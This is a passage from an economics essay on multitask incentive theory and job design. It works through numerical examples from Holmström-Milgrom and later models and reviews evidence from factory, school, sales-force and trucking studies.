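If the employer pays them a $2 commission on output, each works six hours, because at that point further effort costs $2 an hour. But neither spends any time on care, since it earns nothing. Their twelve hours of output are worth $24, or $20 after subtracting the $2 that the extra effort costs each worker. A different commission would not help, because any positive rate stops all care, and $2 is the best rate once care has stopped.

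If the employer splits the jobs, one worker on a fixed wage does four hours of care, worth $16. The other, on the full commission, runs the machines for six hours and produces $12 of output at a cost of $2. The total is $26.

Splitting the jobs therefore gains $2 over the best mixed arrangement. The workers' attitude to risk doesn't affect this result, because neither worker bears any risk. The gain arises because the worker on commission no longer has any care to neglect. If the employer could watch everyone all day, the total would be higher, at $28, because the worker who does the care would also spend two hours on output. With separate jobs he goes home after four hours, since the employer cannot pay him for output without losing the care.

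The division also works only because one willing person can do all the useful care. If the first six hours of care were worth $4 each, two workers on fixed wages could supply them and add two hours of output, for a total of $28. Separate jobs would still yield only $26, because the care worker stops after four hours and the machine operator has no reason to help. Even in the original example, fixed wages would be better if hand-offs cost more than $2 a day.

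An employer can therefore have a reason to sort tasks whether its measures are noisy or missing, but the gains depend on different facts. When measures are noisy, the saving on risk depends on how much noise there is and how much workers dislike risk. When they are missing, the gain from preventing neglect depends on how much valuable work people would do without a reward and how much of it a commission would displace.

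### Forbidding side activities

Employers also shape jobs by deciding what employees may not do. Holmström gives the example of an assignment that an employee can do equally well at home or in the office. At home he can also watch television, exercise or play with his children. He values these activities, which matters to the employer because someone with such freedom will accept a lower salary. The employer can allow or forbid a side activity, but cannot enforce a limit on how long he spends on it.

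Suppose an hour of the main work is worth *p* to the employer and earns the employee a commission of α. The employee keeps busy until the tiredness from another hour of any activity would cancel out the benefit of earning α. He spends time on a side activity until another hour of it is worth only α to him, because beyond that point he would rather earn the commission. His total hours and his hours on each side activity therefore don't depend on what else he is allowed to do. If the employer forbids a side activity, all the time it took goes into the main work.

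The employer should allow an activity if the employee's benefit from it, *v(t)*, is greater than *pt*, where *t* is the number of hours he would choose to spend on it and *p* is the value of an hour of the main work. Equivalently, the employer should allow exactly those activities that give the employee an average benefit of more than *p* an hour (Proposition 3).

Suppose the benefit is 2√*t*. Another hour is then worth 1/√*t*, and the employee stops when this equals α, which happens after 1/α² hours. The activity gives him a benefit of 2/α and costs the employer *p*/α² in lost work. The benefit is greater only if

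α > *p*/2,

so the employer should allow the activity if the employee earns more than half the value of his work, and otherwise forbid it.

If *p* and the commission are both $2, the employee spends a quarter of an hour on the activity. He gets $1 of benefit from it, and the employer loses 50 cents of work. If the commission is 50 cents instead, he spends four hours on it. His benefit rises to $4, but the employer loses $8 of work. A quarter of an hour would still be worthwhile, and an employer who could enforce that limit would allow it. Otherwise, the employer has to exclude the activity, because the employee earns so little from an hour of work that he spends too long on it.

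Whether an employer should forbid an activity can have little to do with how much the employee values it. Keep *p* at $2 and let the commission be $1. An employee values telephone calls at $3 an hour for the first quarter of an hour and gets nothing from talking longer. He values online shopping the same way for the first quarter of an hour, and then at $1.50 an hour for another three hours. For any length of time, shopping is worth at least as much to him as calling. Yet the employer should allow the calls, which bring 75 cents of benefit and cost 50 cents of work, and forbid the shopping, which brings $5.25 and costs $6.50. After the first quarter of an hour, the employee would keep shopping because it is worth more to him than the $1 commission, even though it is worth less than the $2 of work he would otherwise do.

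Proposition 4 connects the rule to measurement. The best commission is

α = *p* / (1 + *rσ²*/*s*)

where *s* is the extra main work that the employee does for each dollar added to the commission. More noise in the measure of the main work lowers the commission. A lower commission makes the employee spend longer on each side activity, so more of them fail the test. The employer should therefore restrict side activities most where the main work is hardest to measure.

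A low commission and tight restrictions also reinforce each other. An employee with many permitted distractions responds strongly to a commission, because a higher rate draws him away from all of them. Once the employer forbids them, the employee has fewer activities to give up, so the commission has less effect and the employer does better to lower it.

In the square-root example, suppose *p* is $2 and the employee's cost of *T* hours of activity is ½(*T* − 8)². When *rσ²* is 1.5, the employer does best to allow the activity and pay $1.19 an hour. When *rσ²* rises to 2, the employer does best to forbid the activity and pay 67 cents an hour. A moderate increase in noise thus replaces some freedom and a strong incentive with a rule and a weak incentive.

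Holmström and Milgrom think this helps explain bureaucracy. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during work hours because he loses commission when he does. An official on a fixed wage loses no pay, so his office forbids such errands. Holmström accepts that bureaucratic rules discourage initiative, but he regards many of them as a substitute for incentive pay where incentive pay would work badly.

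The exclusion argument therefore supports restricting side activities most in jobs whose results are hardest to check. If an employer can measure someone's results exactly, the best commission is the full value of the work, and the employee can decide which side activities are worth the time. This is almost the opposite of the intuition that checkable work belongs in a narrow role. Propositions 6 and 7 do favour jobs made up of checkable tasks, but the reason is that such jobs allow a strong commission. They give no reason to restrict what else the worker does. Using the 1991 paper to justify limits on an AI agent's tools would require the exclusion argument, which applies most strongly when the agent's outputs are hard to check.

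One of two qualifications to the rule in the notes to Holmström's lecture is that a higher commission goes with more freedom only if the value of the work stays the same. In the square-root example, an employee with a commission of $1.50 is allowed to pursue the activity if his work is worth $2 an hour. An employee with a commission of $1.80 is not allowed to if his work is worth $4 an hour, because an hour of distraction loses too much valuable work.

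The model treats uncertainty as noise in the measurement of results. Prendergast instead studied situations where the uncertainty is about which actions will be productive, as when a firm enters a market it knows little about. The employer then wants the employee to respond to conditions there, so greater uncertainty can go with stronger incentives.

Noise affects the permitted activities only through the commission rate, so researchers can test the rule by comparing employees' freedom with their commission rates, without knowing how noisy the measures are. Holmström and Milgrom point to research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on sales in the electronics industry. Independent sales representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while salespeople employed by a firm had fixed wages and could not. Firms were more likely to employ their own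 salespeople when an individual's sales were difficult to measure.

Proposition 4 predicts this pattern, but the pattern gives it only limited support because Holmström and Milgrom have a second explanation for the same facts, based on who owns the customers' goodwill. As with the delivery driver's van, a representative who owns the goodwill needs a high commission, and an employee who doesn't own it needs a fixed wage.

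The model also predicts that people who work at home should have more performance pay, since their employer cannot keep them away from other activities. *Working from home and performance pay* (2025) finds only partial support for this in British data that follow the same people over time. Working from home made people more likely to have collective performance pay, which depends on a group's results, but less likely to have individual performance pay alone. A share in a group's bonus usually gives an employee less reason to work another hour than a bonus for his own results. British employers seem to reward results more when people work at home, but not through the individual commission that the model describes.

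### Tasks that do not come apart

Holmström and Milgrom call their analysis of grouping tasks into jobs a first pass. They designed the model so that incentives alone determine the grouping. It leaves out other factors, such as differences in skill and any advantage in having the same person do two related tasks.

They are also unhappy with the assumption that all tasks are small. In the example with a saving of 1/24, suppose the noisy half of the work is a single indivisible task. The worker who does it already has half the total work, so he can't have the lighter load. The employer can do no better than equal loads, and the saving disappears. With a few large tasks of different sizes, the benefit of equal workloads may outweigh the benefit of sorting.

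Another assumption is that the errors in different measures are unrelated. Suppose flu in the week of the tests lowers arithmetic and spelling scores by the same amount, and each score has a noise variance of 1. If one teacher earns a $1 commission on both, the variance of her pay is 4, because the two errors are always equal. With *r* equal to 1, the charge for risk is $2. If two teachers take one subject each, each has a variance of 1 and the charges total $1. The school can reduce the risk further by comparing the two teachers, since flu doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If the errors tend to cancel out, the same teacher should take both subjects. An employer who sorts tasks only by the amount of noise could easily put tasks with the same source of error into one job and expose one person to all of it.

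In the model, an hour on any task is a perfect substitute for an hour on any other. This rules out the case in the teacher's cost function where teaching arithmetic makes teaching essays easier, so the model omits one of the best reasons to keep tasks together. People in the model also do the same tasks forever. Holmström and Milgrom thought an extended model could handle job rotation by letting everyone learn from past results how difficult the work is.

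The most serious limitation, which also arose with factory work, is that an employer often can't separate quantity from quality. Splitting the jobs in the machine example was worth $26 because one person could run the machines while another cleaned and oiled them. Suppose instead that care means making each part accurately, which only the person making the part can do. The jobs then have to stay mixed, and they are worth $24 on a fixed wage but only $20 on commission, so the fixed wage is better. To make a commission worthwhile, the employer would have to find a way to measure accuracy, for instance by hiring an inspector.

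## When combining tasks works better than splitting them

An employer may do better to give two tasks to one person even when it can separate them. The 1991 argument for sorting tasks by how easily the employer can measure them depends on the assumptions that workers dislike risk, that salaries can fall as low as necessary, and that each measurable task has its own measure. Economists have since changed each assumption, and several of the changes favour broader jobs.

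### Workers who cannot be fined

In the 1991 model, the employer can recover the cost of a generous commission by lowering the salary, even below zero. Many real workers cannot pay their employer when results are poor, a restriction economists call *limited liability*. The employer then has to motivate them with bonuses alone, and a bonus large enough to get the work done usually more than compensates them for the effort.

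Suppose a firm has two projects. Each succeeds 80% of the time if its manager works hard and 40% of the time otherwise. Hard work on a project costs the manager $1, and managers don't mind risk. If each project has its own manager, hard work raises that manager's chance of earning a success bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $2.50 to make the work worthwhile. The firm then expects to pay $2 per project, or $4 in total, for effort that costs the managers $2.

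If one manager runs both projects, the firm can offer a single bonus of $4.17, payable only if both succeed. That happens 64% of the time when the manager works hard on both, so the expected cost falls to $2.67. A manager who neglects one project risks losing the reward for the other, and this threat replaces the fine that the firm cannot impose. Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, identified this saving as a reason to combine projects. But he also found that managers may end up overloaded and work harder than is efficient.

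The saving is possible even when one measure covers all the tasks. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignment*, studies a single project that depends on several tasks, where the employer sees only whether the project succeeds. Suppose there are two tasks, each again costing $1 of effort. The chance of success is 20% with no hard work, 60% with hard work on one task and 80% with hard work on both. The tasks are substitutes here, because the second adds less than the first. Two workers would each need a $5 bonus if the project succeeds, since each adds only 20 points to the chance of success when the other works hard, and the employer would expect to pay $8. One worker with both tasks would also need a $5 bonus, but it would motivate hard work on both, so the employer would expect to pay $4.

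If the chances are 20%, 40% and 70% instead, the tasks are complements, because the first adds 20 percentage points and the second adds 30. Giving both tasks to one worker cuts the expected cost from $4.67 to $2.80. If the employer can also see whether one particular task was done, and pays nothing to a worker who skipped it, the expected cost falls to $3.33 with two workers and $2.33 with one.

Balmaceda makes an exception for complementary tasks when success is worth too little to justify hard work on every task. A worker assigned two complementary tasks works hard on both or neither. In the example, the worker doesn't work hard on either task for a bonus below $4, but works hard on both for $4. With a separate worker for each task, the employer could pay for hard work on only one task.

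However, the paper's cost formulas seem to leave no case in which the employer would want to pay for hard work on only one task. Hard work on one task requires a $5 bonus, which costs $2 on average and raises the chance of success by 20 points, so it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $10. Paying one worker to do both tasks costs $2.80 on average and raises the chance by 50 points, so it is worthwhile once success is worth more than $5.60. Whenever hard work on one task is worth paying for, paying for both is better. The algebra gives the same result for any number of equally important complementary tasks. In the basic model, then, limited liability favours combining tasks more consistently than the stated exception suggests.

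With a single bonus of exactly $4, the worker with two complementary tasks is barely willing to do them, so he stops working hard on both if the cost of effort rises by a cent per task. The firm can pay extra to guard against this, but that uses up some of the saving. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find that the best incentive schemes in their model are generally fragile in this way, and that workers can also concentrate too heavily on some of their tasks.

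### Workers who know how to raise their score

Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about workers who cannot be fined. In this model, the firm cannot pay for the results it wants, so it pays for a performance score and for total hours. After signing the contract, the worker may learn which tasks will raise the score most. The firm narrows jobs to limit the damage when workers use this knowledge.

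For example, a salesperson wins new customers and looks after existing ones. On any day, an hour of either activity adds either one or three points to the score, with equal probability, and the salesperson knows which before starting work. An hour spent winning new customers is worth $1 when it adds one point and $3 when it adds three. An hour spent on existing customers is worth $2 either way. Working *t* hours on either activity costs the salesperson ½*t²*.

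With two workers, the firm can pay 50 cents a point for winning new customers and $1 an hour for looking after existing ones, for an expected profit of $2.25 a day. With one worker in a combined job, it has to use the same rates for both activities, and the best it can do is 25 cents a point plus 50 cents an hour. These rates give the worker too little reason to pursue new customers on a good day, and encourage extra visits to existing customers on days when those visits earn more points but do no more good. Expected profit falls to about $2.13.

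Splitting the job therefore gains 12.5 cents. But if each worker must also receive a guaranteed minimum, hiring a second person adds that minimum to the cost, and the combined job is better once the minimum exceeds 12.5 cents. Balmaceda proves that there is always a threshold below which every task gets its own worker and above which at least one job contains several tasks.

Both his papers assume that workers are indifferent to risk and cannot be fined, and in both a broad job saves on pay. They differ mainly in the performance measure. In the 2014 paper, the bonus depends on the success the employer wants, so a worker cannot raise his expected pay without making success more likely. In the 2011 paper, the score is an imperfect substitute for value, and the worker knows more about it than the firm does. If the firm in the 2011 model could pay for true output, it would put every task into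 one job.

In the 1991 model, competition between tasks for a worker's time is a reason to separate them, but in the 2011 model, stronger competition makes broad jobs more attractive. A worker who doesn't mind how his hours are divided will concentrate on whichever task counts most toward the score that day, so the broad job behaves more like a job with a single task. Broad jobs are also more likely to be best for workers who care about doing good work, because these workers are less tempted to chase the score. Psychologists who favour varied jobs usually argue that variety motivates people, but in this model motivation is a reason to give people varied jobs.

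### Measures of a joint result

An employer can often see how well a whole job turned out but not how well each part went. In *Job Design, Delegation, and Cooperation*, Itoh (1993) asks whether one person or two should do a pair of tasks when the employer has only a noisy measure of the combined result. The workers in his model dislike risk, as they do in the 1991 model, and do no work without a commission.

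Their cost of effort is the teacher's cost function without the terms for enjoyment, so a larger *g* again means that the tasks compete more strongly. If each unit of effort is worth $1 and *R* stands for *rσ²*, the joint surplus under the best commission is

two specialists: 1 / (1 + *R*)

one worker with both tasks: 2 / [(1 + *g*)(2 + (1 + *g*)*R*)].

With *R* equal to 1, two specialists produce a surplus of 50 cents. One worker doing both tasks produces 67 cents if the tasks are independent, and remains the better choice until *g* reaches about 0.24. If the employer could see everyone's effort, it would prefer specialists whenever *g* was above zero, because two people with one task each tire less than one person with two. But when it sees only the joint result, both specialists need a commission on that result, and each bears all of its noise. If one worker does both tasks, the employer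 has to compensate only one person for risk instead of two, at a given commission.

Even if the noise is enormous, one worker is better than two specialists only when *g* is below about 0.41. If the tasks make each other easier, *g* is negative, a case outside Itoh's model. Combining them is then better with or without noise, because specialists lose the benefit of doing the tasks together. At *g* = −0.5 and *R* = 1, the same formula gives a surplus of $1.60 for one worker and $0.50 for the specialists.

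The employer can also let two people work on both tasks. When *g* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, two specialists produce a surplus of 50 cents, and one worker with both tasks produces only 38. If each specialist keeps a 50-cent commission but may also work on the other's task, each does a third of a unit of each task instead of half a unit of one, and the surplus rises to 75 cents. The 1991 rule against sharing tasks doesn't apply because both workers already bear the noise in the joint measure, so sharing adds no risk.

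Sharing tasks is less attractive if the employer has separate measures with a common source of error, like the flu in the school example, and compares the workers to reduce the effect of that error. A worker paid by comparison gains when the other does badly, so the employer has to keep each worker away from the other's task. Itoh showed in 1992 that employers should promote cooperation when the errors are only weakly related.

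He also considers an owner who does one of the tasks herself. If she raises the worker's share of the joint result, she keeps less and has less reason to do her own part. Without noise, this arrangement produces a surplus of 75 cents, while two specialists produce $1. With *R* equal to 1, it produces 67 cents and the specialists produce 50, because the noise affects one person's pay instead of two. An owner should therefore hand over both tasks when the joint result is easy to measure, and may do better to keep one when it isn't.

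Corts gives a different reason for making several people accountable for the same result. Suppose two salespeople serve two customers, and each customer needs both selling and after-sales care. A unit of either is worth $1, but a unit of selling raises the customer's recorded revenue by $2, while a unit of care raises it by $1. Recorded revenue is the only performance measure. Each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort spent on it, and effort on one doesn't make the other harder.

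If each salesperson has their own customer, the best commission is 60 cents. Each salesperson then provides 1.2 units of selling and 0.6 units of care, when one unit of each would be ideal, and the total surplus is $1.80. The firm can instead have one person sell to both customers for a 50-cent commission and the other care for both for a $1 commission. Both activities then reach the ideal level, and the total surplus rises to $2.

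Corts calls this arrangement a team because both people's pay depends on the revenue from both customers. Each customer's bad luck therefore reduces two people's pay, and once *rσ²* exceeds about 0.30, the firm does better to give each salesperson his own customer. The example is an argument against making one person responsible for each measured result when the measure weights his tasks badly. It doesn't support more varied jobs, because the team still assigns different activities to different people.

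It also affects the 1991 sorting rule. Suppose revenue from the first customer is an exact measure and revenue from the second is a useless one. Under the rule, one worker would get both of the first customer's tasks and produce a surplus of 90 cents, while the other worker did nothing. If each worker instead took one of those tasks, the surplus would be $1. The rule fails here partly because nobody works without a commission, so the badly measured tasks get no voluntary effort that needs protecting.

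Combining tasks can also work better when one measure covers two tasks. Corts shows that tasks can be redefined to have one measure each only if there are as many independent measures as tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom had thought an economist could always do this, so that assuming one measure per task involved no real loss. When risk doesn't matter, an employer can generally get the ideal effort on every task only if each worker's pay depends on at least as many independent measures as he has tasks.

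### Reputation and conflicting tasks

People also work to impress future employers, even without a promised reward, but only if outsiders can learn something about their ability from the results. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) discuss these implicit incentives, along with how tasks compete for effort and conflict with each other, and then ask how employers should group tasks into jobs. Their earlier paper *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies the idea to government officials, who seldom have performance pay.

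Suppose an official's results are the sum of ability, effort and luck, and ability and luck each have a variance of 1. When results are one unit better than expected, outsiders attribute half of that unit to ability. Even if they know that all officials work hard to impress them, an official who worked less would look less able, so the incentive to work hard remains.

If the official takes on a second task that requires no particular ability and involves luck with a variance of 2, and outsiders see only the total, they attribute a quarter of any improvement to ability. Extra effort then does half as much for the official's reputation. But if the second task draws on the same ability and has the same amount of luck as the first, outsiders attribute two thirds to ability, and the incentive becomes stronger. This fits Balmaceda's summary of the 1999 model, that people should specialize in tasks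 that require similar talents. The career argument therefore favours a focused job, which can include more than one task.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* finds that officials have weaker incentives when they pursue several missions than when they specialize, especially if outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is really pursuing. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy. For elected offices, *Multitask, Accountability, and Institutional Design*, by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, finds several trade-offs in choosing between one leader and several, because voters are also trying to learn how competent leaders are at different tasks.

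Career concerns can also distort effort. In *Strategic Shirking*, DeVaro and Gürtler describe workers who shift effort between tasks early on to influence which job they get later. A firm may respond by committing to keep everyone on both tasks, so that workers gain less from shifting their effort. But the firm then cannot move people into specialized jobs, even when their early results suggest it should.

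The case for splitting is simpler when tasks conflict. Suppose an investigator must look for evidence both for and against a decision, and pay depends only on which way the evidence points overall. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides is then paid the same as one who finds nothing. As Balmaceda reports, Dewatripont and Tirole showed in 1999 that it is better to give the two searches to different people, because no reward based on the balance of evidence can make one person work harder on both.

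### Promises that no court can enforce

A manager can often recognize good work that no contract could define. An employer can promise a bonus for such work, but the worker has to trust the employer to pay it. Economists call this arrangement a *relational contract*. It holds only if the employer would lose more by breaking that trust than it would save by withholding the bonus.

Combining tasks can make a promised bonus easier to believe in. Suppose a firm promises $1,000 if the year goes well, and losing its workers' trust would cost it $1,500. One person in charge of everything can rely on the promise, because breaking it would save the firm only $1,000. If the firm divides the work between two people and promises each the same bonus for the same overall result, it could save $2,000 by paying neither, so they should not believe the promise.

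Schöttner (2008), in *Relational Contracts, Multitasking, and Job Design*, analyses three tasks with only one imperfect performance measure that a contract can use. Giving a worker an additional task strengthens the informal agreement to pay that worker a bonus. Broad jobs are therefore best when pay based on the formal measure would badly distort effort in a two-task job, which is more likely if the two tasks are substitutes. But an earlier version of the analysis, *Relational contracts and job design* (Schöttner, 2005), finds that splitting the tasks is best when informal agreements based on the firm's value are impossible.

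More trust doesn't always lead to broader jobs, though. In Ishihara's model, from *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts* (2016), separate jobs reduce the misallocation of effort but make informal promises harder to keep. Separation is best if and only if people place enough weight on the future. An employer with a lot to lose can make credible promises to several people and therefore has less need to combine their work. Gürtler finds that an employer in a long-term relationship is less likely to delegate both of two tasks than one limited to formal contracts, because doing one task herself lets her use informal agreements much more widely.

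The table lists the main conditions separately, although a real job may meet several that push in opposite directions.

| Condition | Direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own measure, and the measures differ greatly in noise | Splitting | A strong commission can apply where it creates little risk |
| Workers cannot be fined, and the bonus depends on the result the employer wants | Combining | One bonus motivates several tasks |
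| The same, but tasks are complements and success is worth little | Splitting, according to Balmaceda; apparently no effect under his cost formulas | Separate workers allow hard work on only some tasks, but the employer never seems to gain from it |
| Workers know how to raise an imperfect score | Splitting, unless each extra worker has a high guaranteed minimum | Each task can have its own rates of pay |
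| The employer sees only a joint result, and the tasks compete weakly | Combining | One person bears the noise instead of two |
| The employer sees only a joint result, and the tasks compete strongly | Splitting, or letting several people share all the tasks | One person doing everything tires too quickly |
| Doing one task makes another easier | Combining | Separate workers lose the benefit |
| One measure gives two tasks the wrong weights, and there is little noise | Dividing responsibility for each result | Each worker can have a different commission on the same measure |
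| Success in one task cancels out success in another | Splitting | The overall result hides the effort put into both |
| Workers care about reputation, and the tasks need different abilities | Usually splitting | Unrelated results make ability harder to judge |
| Workers care about reputation, and the tasks need the same ability | Combining | More results reveal more about that ability |
| Informal bonuses are possible but trust is limited | Combining | The employer has fewer promises to keep |
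| Informal bonuses are impossible, or people place great weight on the future | Splitting | A broad job either gains no credibility or doesn't need it |

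## Evidence from firms, factories and schools

The claim that a bonus for one task draws effort away from another has been tested much more directly than the rest of this theory. The best tests are experiments in which researchers change people's pay and then measure the work that the pay doesn't reward. Evidence on how employers divide work into jobs comes mostly from comparisons between firms.

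### Faster work and more defects

To find out whether a bonus harms unmeasured work, researchers have to measure that work without the workers or their managers knowing the results. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this at five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and GPS attachments, or did simple assembly. Their employers counted how much each person produced, but inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made those they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every piece and noted who had made it.

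Each worker started with a normal period of three to eight hours. On one of the next two days, the worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. On the other day, the worker received only a letter encouraging hard work. A random draw decided who was offered the bonus first, so the researchers could compare the same person under both conditions.

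The bonus raised hourly output by 16% compared with the letter. The defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, averaged 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

Hong and colleagues put the increase in defects at 72%, although 1.6 is only a third more than 1.2. The larger figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of each worker's hourly defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no mistakes, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. As a result, an hour with one mistake instead of none counts as a very large proportional rise. The researchers report that the size of the added number doesn't change their conclusions, but the direction of the effect is still more reliable than the 72%.

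The letter alone raised output 9% above its level in the normal period, and in the regression it did not raise the defect rate. Workers could therefore speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, which suggests the bonus changed what they paid attention to. But workers also sped up more with the bonus than with the letter, and mistakes may become harder to avoid above a certain speed.

Quality fell far less than in Proposition 1, where any commission at all makes the contractor stop taking care. If each unit allows only one possible mistake, 100 units an hour with 1.2 defects would become 116 units with about 1.9 defects, so the number of good units would rise from about 99 to 114. Hong and colleagues also find that output rose after subtracting defects. Whether a firm would profit depends on how much a faulty alarm costs it, which they did not study.

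Nearly all of the response came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage.

| Normal pay | Output with the letter, compared with the normal period | Output with the bonus, compared with the normal period | Rise in defects linked to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +21.1% | +50.1% | 97% |
| Piece rate | +1.2%, not statistically significant | +4.9% | Not statistically significant |

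In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage. They suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing about as much as they could.

Piece rates may still reduce quality. According to the theory, workers on piece rates had already moved effort from quality to quantity before the experiment, and testing an additional bonus cannot detect that earlier loss. The firms also chose their own pay systems, three using hourly wages and two using piece rates, so another difference between the factories could explain the contrast. Hong and colleagues think this unlikely because each factory had chosen its pay system to suit its main products, while the experiment used minor supporting tasks.

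### Unrewarded work that managers can see

Most earlier studies had found weaker effects or none. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment that Hossain and List ran in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality. A bonus for quantity caused no detectable loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor saw a similar result when an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees worked much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

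Hong and colleagues conclude that people may neglect unrewarded work only when nobody can observe it. A worker whose manager can see careless work may fear for his reputation or a future promotion, even if his contract doesn't mention quality. Economists added similar informal incentives to the theory after 1991. Making work observable is also cheaper for employers than redesigning the job. A clock factory, for example, could record who assembled each clock without paying anyone for accuracy.

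The evidence for this explanation is indirect, however, because it comes from comparing studies of different tasks and people. The Fujian experiment could not test the explanation because quality stayed hidden from managers throughout. In a direct test, researchers would tell a random half of the workers that their manager could trace defects to them, and then offer everyone the same bonus for speed.

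### Exam results in Kenya

A trial in Kenya is more directly relevant to the dispute about teachers' pay. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a programme that rewarded primary school teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A random draw assigned 50 rural schools to the programme and 50 to a comparison group, according to a 2012 review by Glewwe and colleagues.

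According to the review, schools might respond in worse ways than teaching to the test, such as raising their average score by making weak pupils repeat a year or drop out. The programme therefore penalized teachers when pupils missed the exam. The dropout rate did not change, and more of the enrolled pupils took the exam.

Scores rose on the exams linked to the reward, but not on unrelated exams. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but did not come to school more often or set more homework. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* adds that the gains dropped off after the programme ended.

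Pupils showed no gain or loss on the unrelated exams, so the trial did not find that teachers had neglected anything valuable. The result looks more like the case of the help desk technician who closes tickets without solving problems, because test preparation raised the rewarded scores without giving pupils knowledge they could use in other exams.

Glewwe and colleagues also argue that a bonus for test scores is unlikely to displace much creative teaching in many developing countries, because teachers there teach mostly by rote. This fits the 1991 model, in which the case for weak incentives depends on people already doing valuable work without a reward. A similar bonus could do more harm in a school where teachers spend a lot of time on essays and discussion. Hong and colleagues cite an Indian trial by Muralidharan and Sundararaman that also found no harm to unrewarded measures.

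### Who employs the sales force

These experiments changed the rewards but not the jobs. For evidence that firms organize work differently when it is hard to measure, Holmström and Milgrom relied on the study of electronics sales forces described earlier, Anderson and Schmittlein's *Integration of the Sales Force* (1984). It found that firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople when performance was hard to measure. They were also more likely to do so when the work required knowledge or relationships of little use elsewhere, and the combination of the two conditions had an additional effect.

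Anderson and Schmittlein were testing a different theory, Oliver Williamson's account of transaction costs, and some of its predictions failed. For instance, the theory implied that the frequency of transactions would matter, but they found no evidence that it did. Holmström and Milgrom's model can explain the results, but they already knew them when they wrote their 1991 paper, so the results were not an independent test of the model.

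Comparisons between firms are also difficult to interpret, because a manufacturer whose salespeople are hard to evaluate may sell more complicated products, and that complexity could be why it employs them directly. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a case in which measurement changes while the product stays the same.

### Computers in trucks

American trucking fleets began to install on-board computers in the late 1980s. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) studied how the computers affected who owned the trucks, and drew conclusions about drivers' jobs from the results.

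Some truck drivers only drive, while others also unload, sort and store the cargo. A fleet manager knows how far a driver has travelled and when he returned, but not how he divided his time between driving and other work. A driver with both duties can take a long time over unloading and then speed to the next stop. Fleets may loosen their schedules in response, which weakens the incentive for punctuality in order to protect the rest of the job.

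Unloading also makes it harder to predict when a truck will be free. Managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could forecast a delivery to within half an hour if the driver only drove, but to within two or three hours if he had many other duties. Predictability matters most to independent trucking companies, which depend on finding the next load quickly. Companies that want drivers to handle cargo are more likely to use their own trucks.

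Fleets could choose between two kinds of computer. A trip recorder logged the truck's speed and the length of every stop, and the driver handed in the data when he got back. Managers could then see how he had spent his time, but too late to help them find the next load. The more advanced kind recorded the same information and also let dispatchers locate the truck and send messages during the trip.

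Baker and Hubbard expected trip recorders to make mixed jobs easier to supervise and so to encourage companies to ship goods in their own trucks. They expected the extra features of the advanced computers to favour independent carriers. They expected trip recorders to make no difference for loads such as gravel, which the driver only has to dump on arrival.

Baker and Hubbard tested these predictions with government surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997. Each survey sampled trucks at random, so they could not follow individual trucks over time. Instead, they sorted the trucks into 2,773 narrow groups by state, cargo, trailer type and distance, such as trucks in New Jersey that carried chemicals over long distances in tankers. They then compared changes in the groups' use of computers with changes in ownership. This method, known as *first differencing*, removes the influence of anything about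 a group that stays the same between surveys. Comparing fleets with and without computers at one date would not test the predictions, because the fleets might differ in many other ways.

Almost no tractor-trailers had on-board computers in 1987, but 34% had them in 1997. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more in one group than in another, the share of trucks in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with advanced computers on 20% of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards independent carriers.

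The third prediction provides the best evidence that the design of drivers' jobs played a role. For food and mixed cargo, which drivers often unload, a 20-point increase in the use of trip recorders was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards companies' own fleets. For cargo such as lumber and machinery, there was almost no shift. If the shift had occurred only because growing companies bought both trucks and computers, it should have appeared for lumber too.

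First differencing cannot control for things that changed during the period. For example, more regular deliveries in some groups could have encouraged companies both to buy their own trucks and to install trip recorders. Baker and Hubbard therefore looked for reasons to install a computer that had nothing to do with ownership. Because states tax fuel according to the miles driven within their borders, a computer saves more paperwork for trucks that often cross state lines. But this was a reason to buy either kind of computer, so the estimates were too imprecise to separate the effects of the two.

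One result also clearly contradicted the first prediction. On short hauls between 1987 and 1992, a 20-point increase in trip recorder use went with a shift of about 4.5 points towards *independent* carriers. Baker and Hubbard note that the stronger results after 1992 fit the common view that organizations take time to adjust to new technology. Slow adjustment could explain the lack of an early effect, but not an effect in the opposite direction.

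The surveys measured the change in ownership but did not record what drivers did apart from driving. The change in their jobs is therefore an inference from the model and from the difference between types of cargo.

If the inference is correct, better measurement made jobs broader. A manager who cannot see how a driver divides his time has a reason to limit him to driving, and that reason weakens once a computer logs every stop. Narrow jobs would then be partly a substitute for good measurement, and they would lose some of their advantage when measurement gets cheaper, as it may for other kinds of work with AI graders.

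In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2000), Baker and Hubbard find that adoption of the same computers led to fewer driver-owned trucks, especially on long hauls, and that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with a computer on board. In the earlier delivery van example, ownership gave the driver a reason to look after the vehicle, and a computer that records harsh braking can provide some of that incentive.

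### The cost of splitting teachers' jobs

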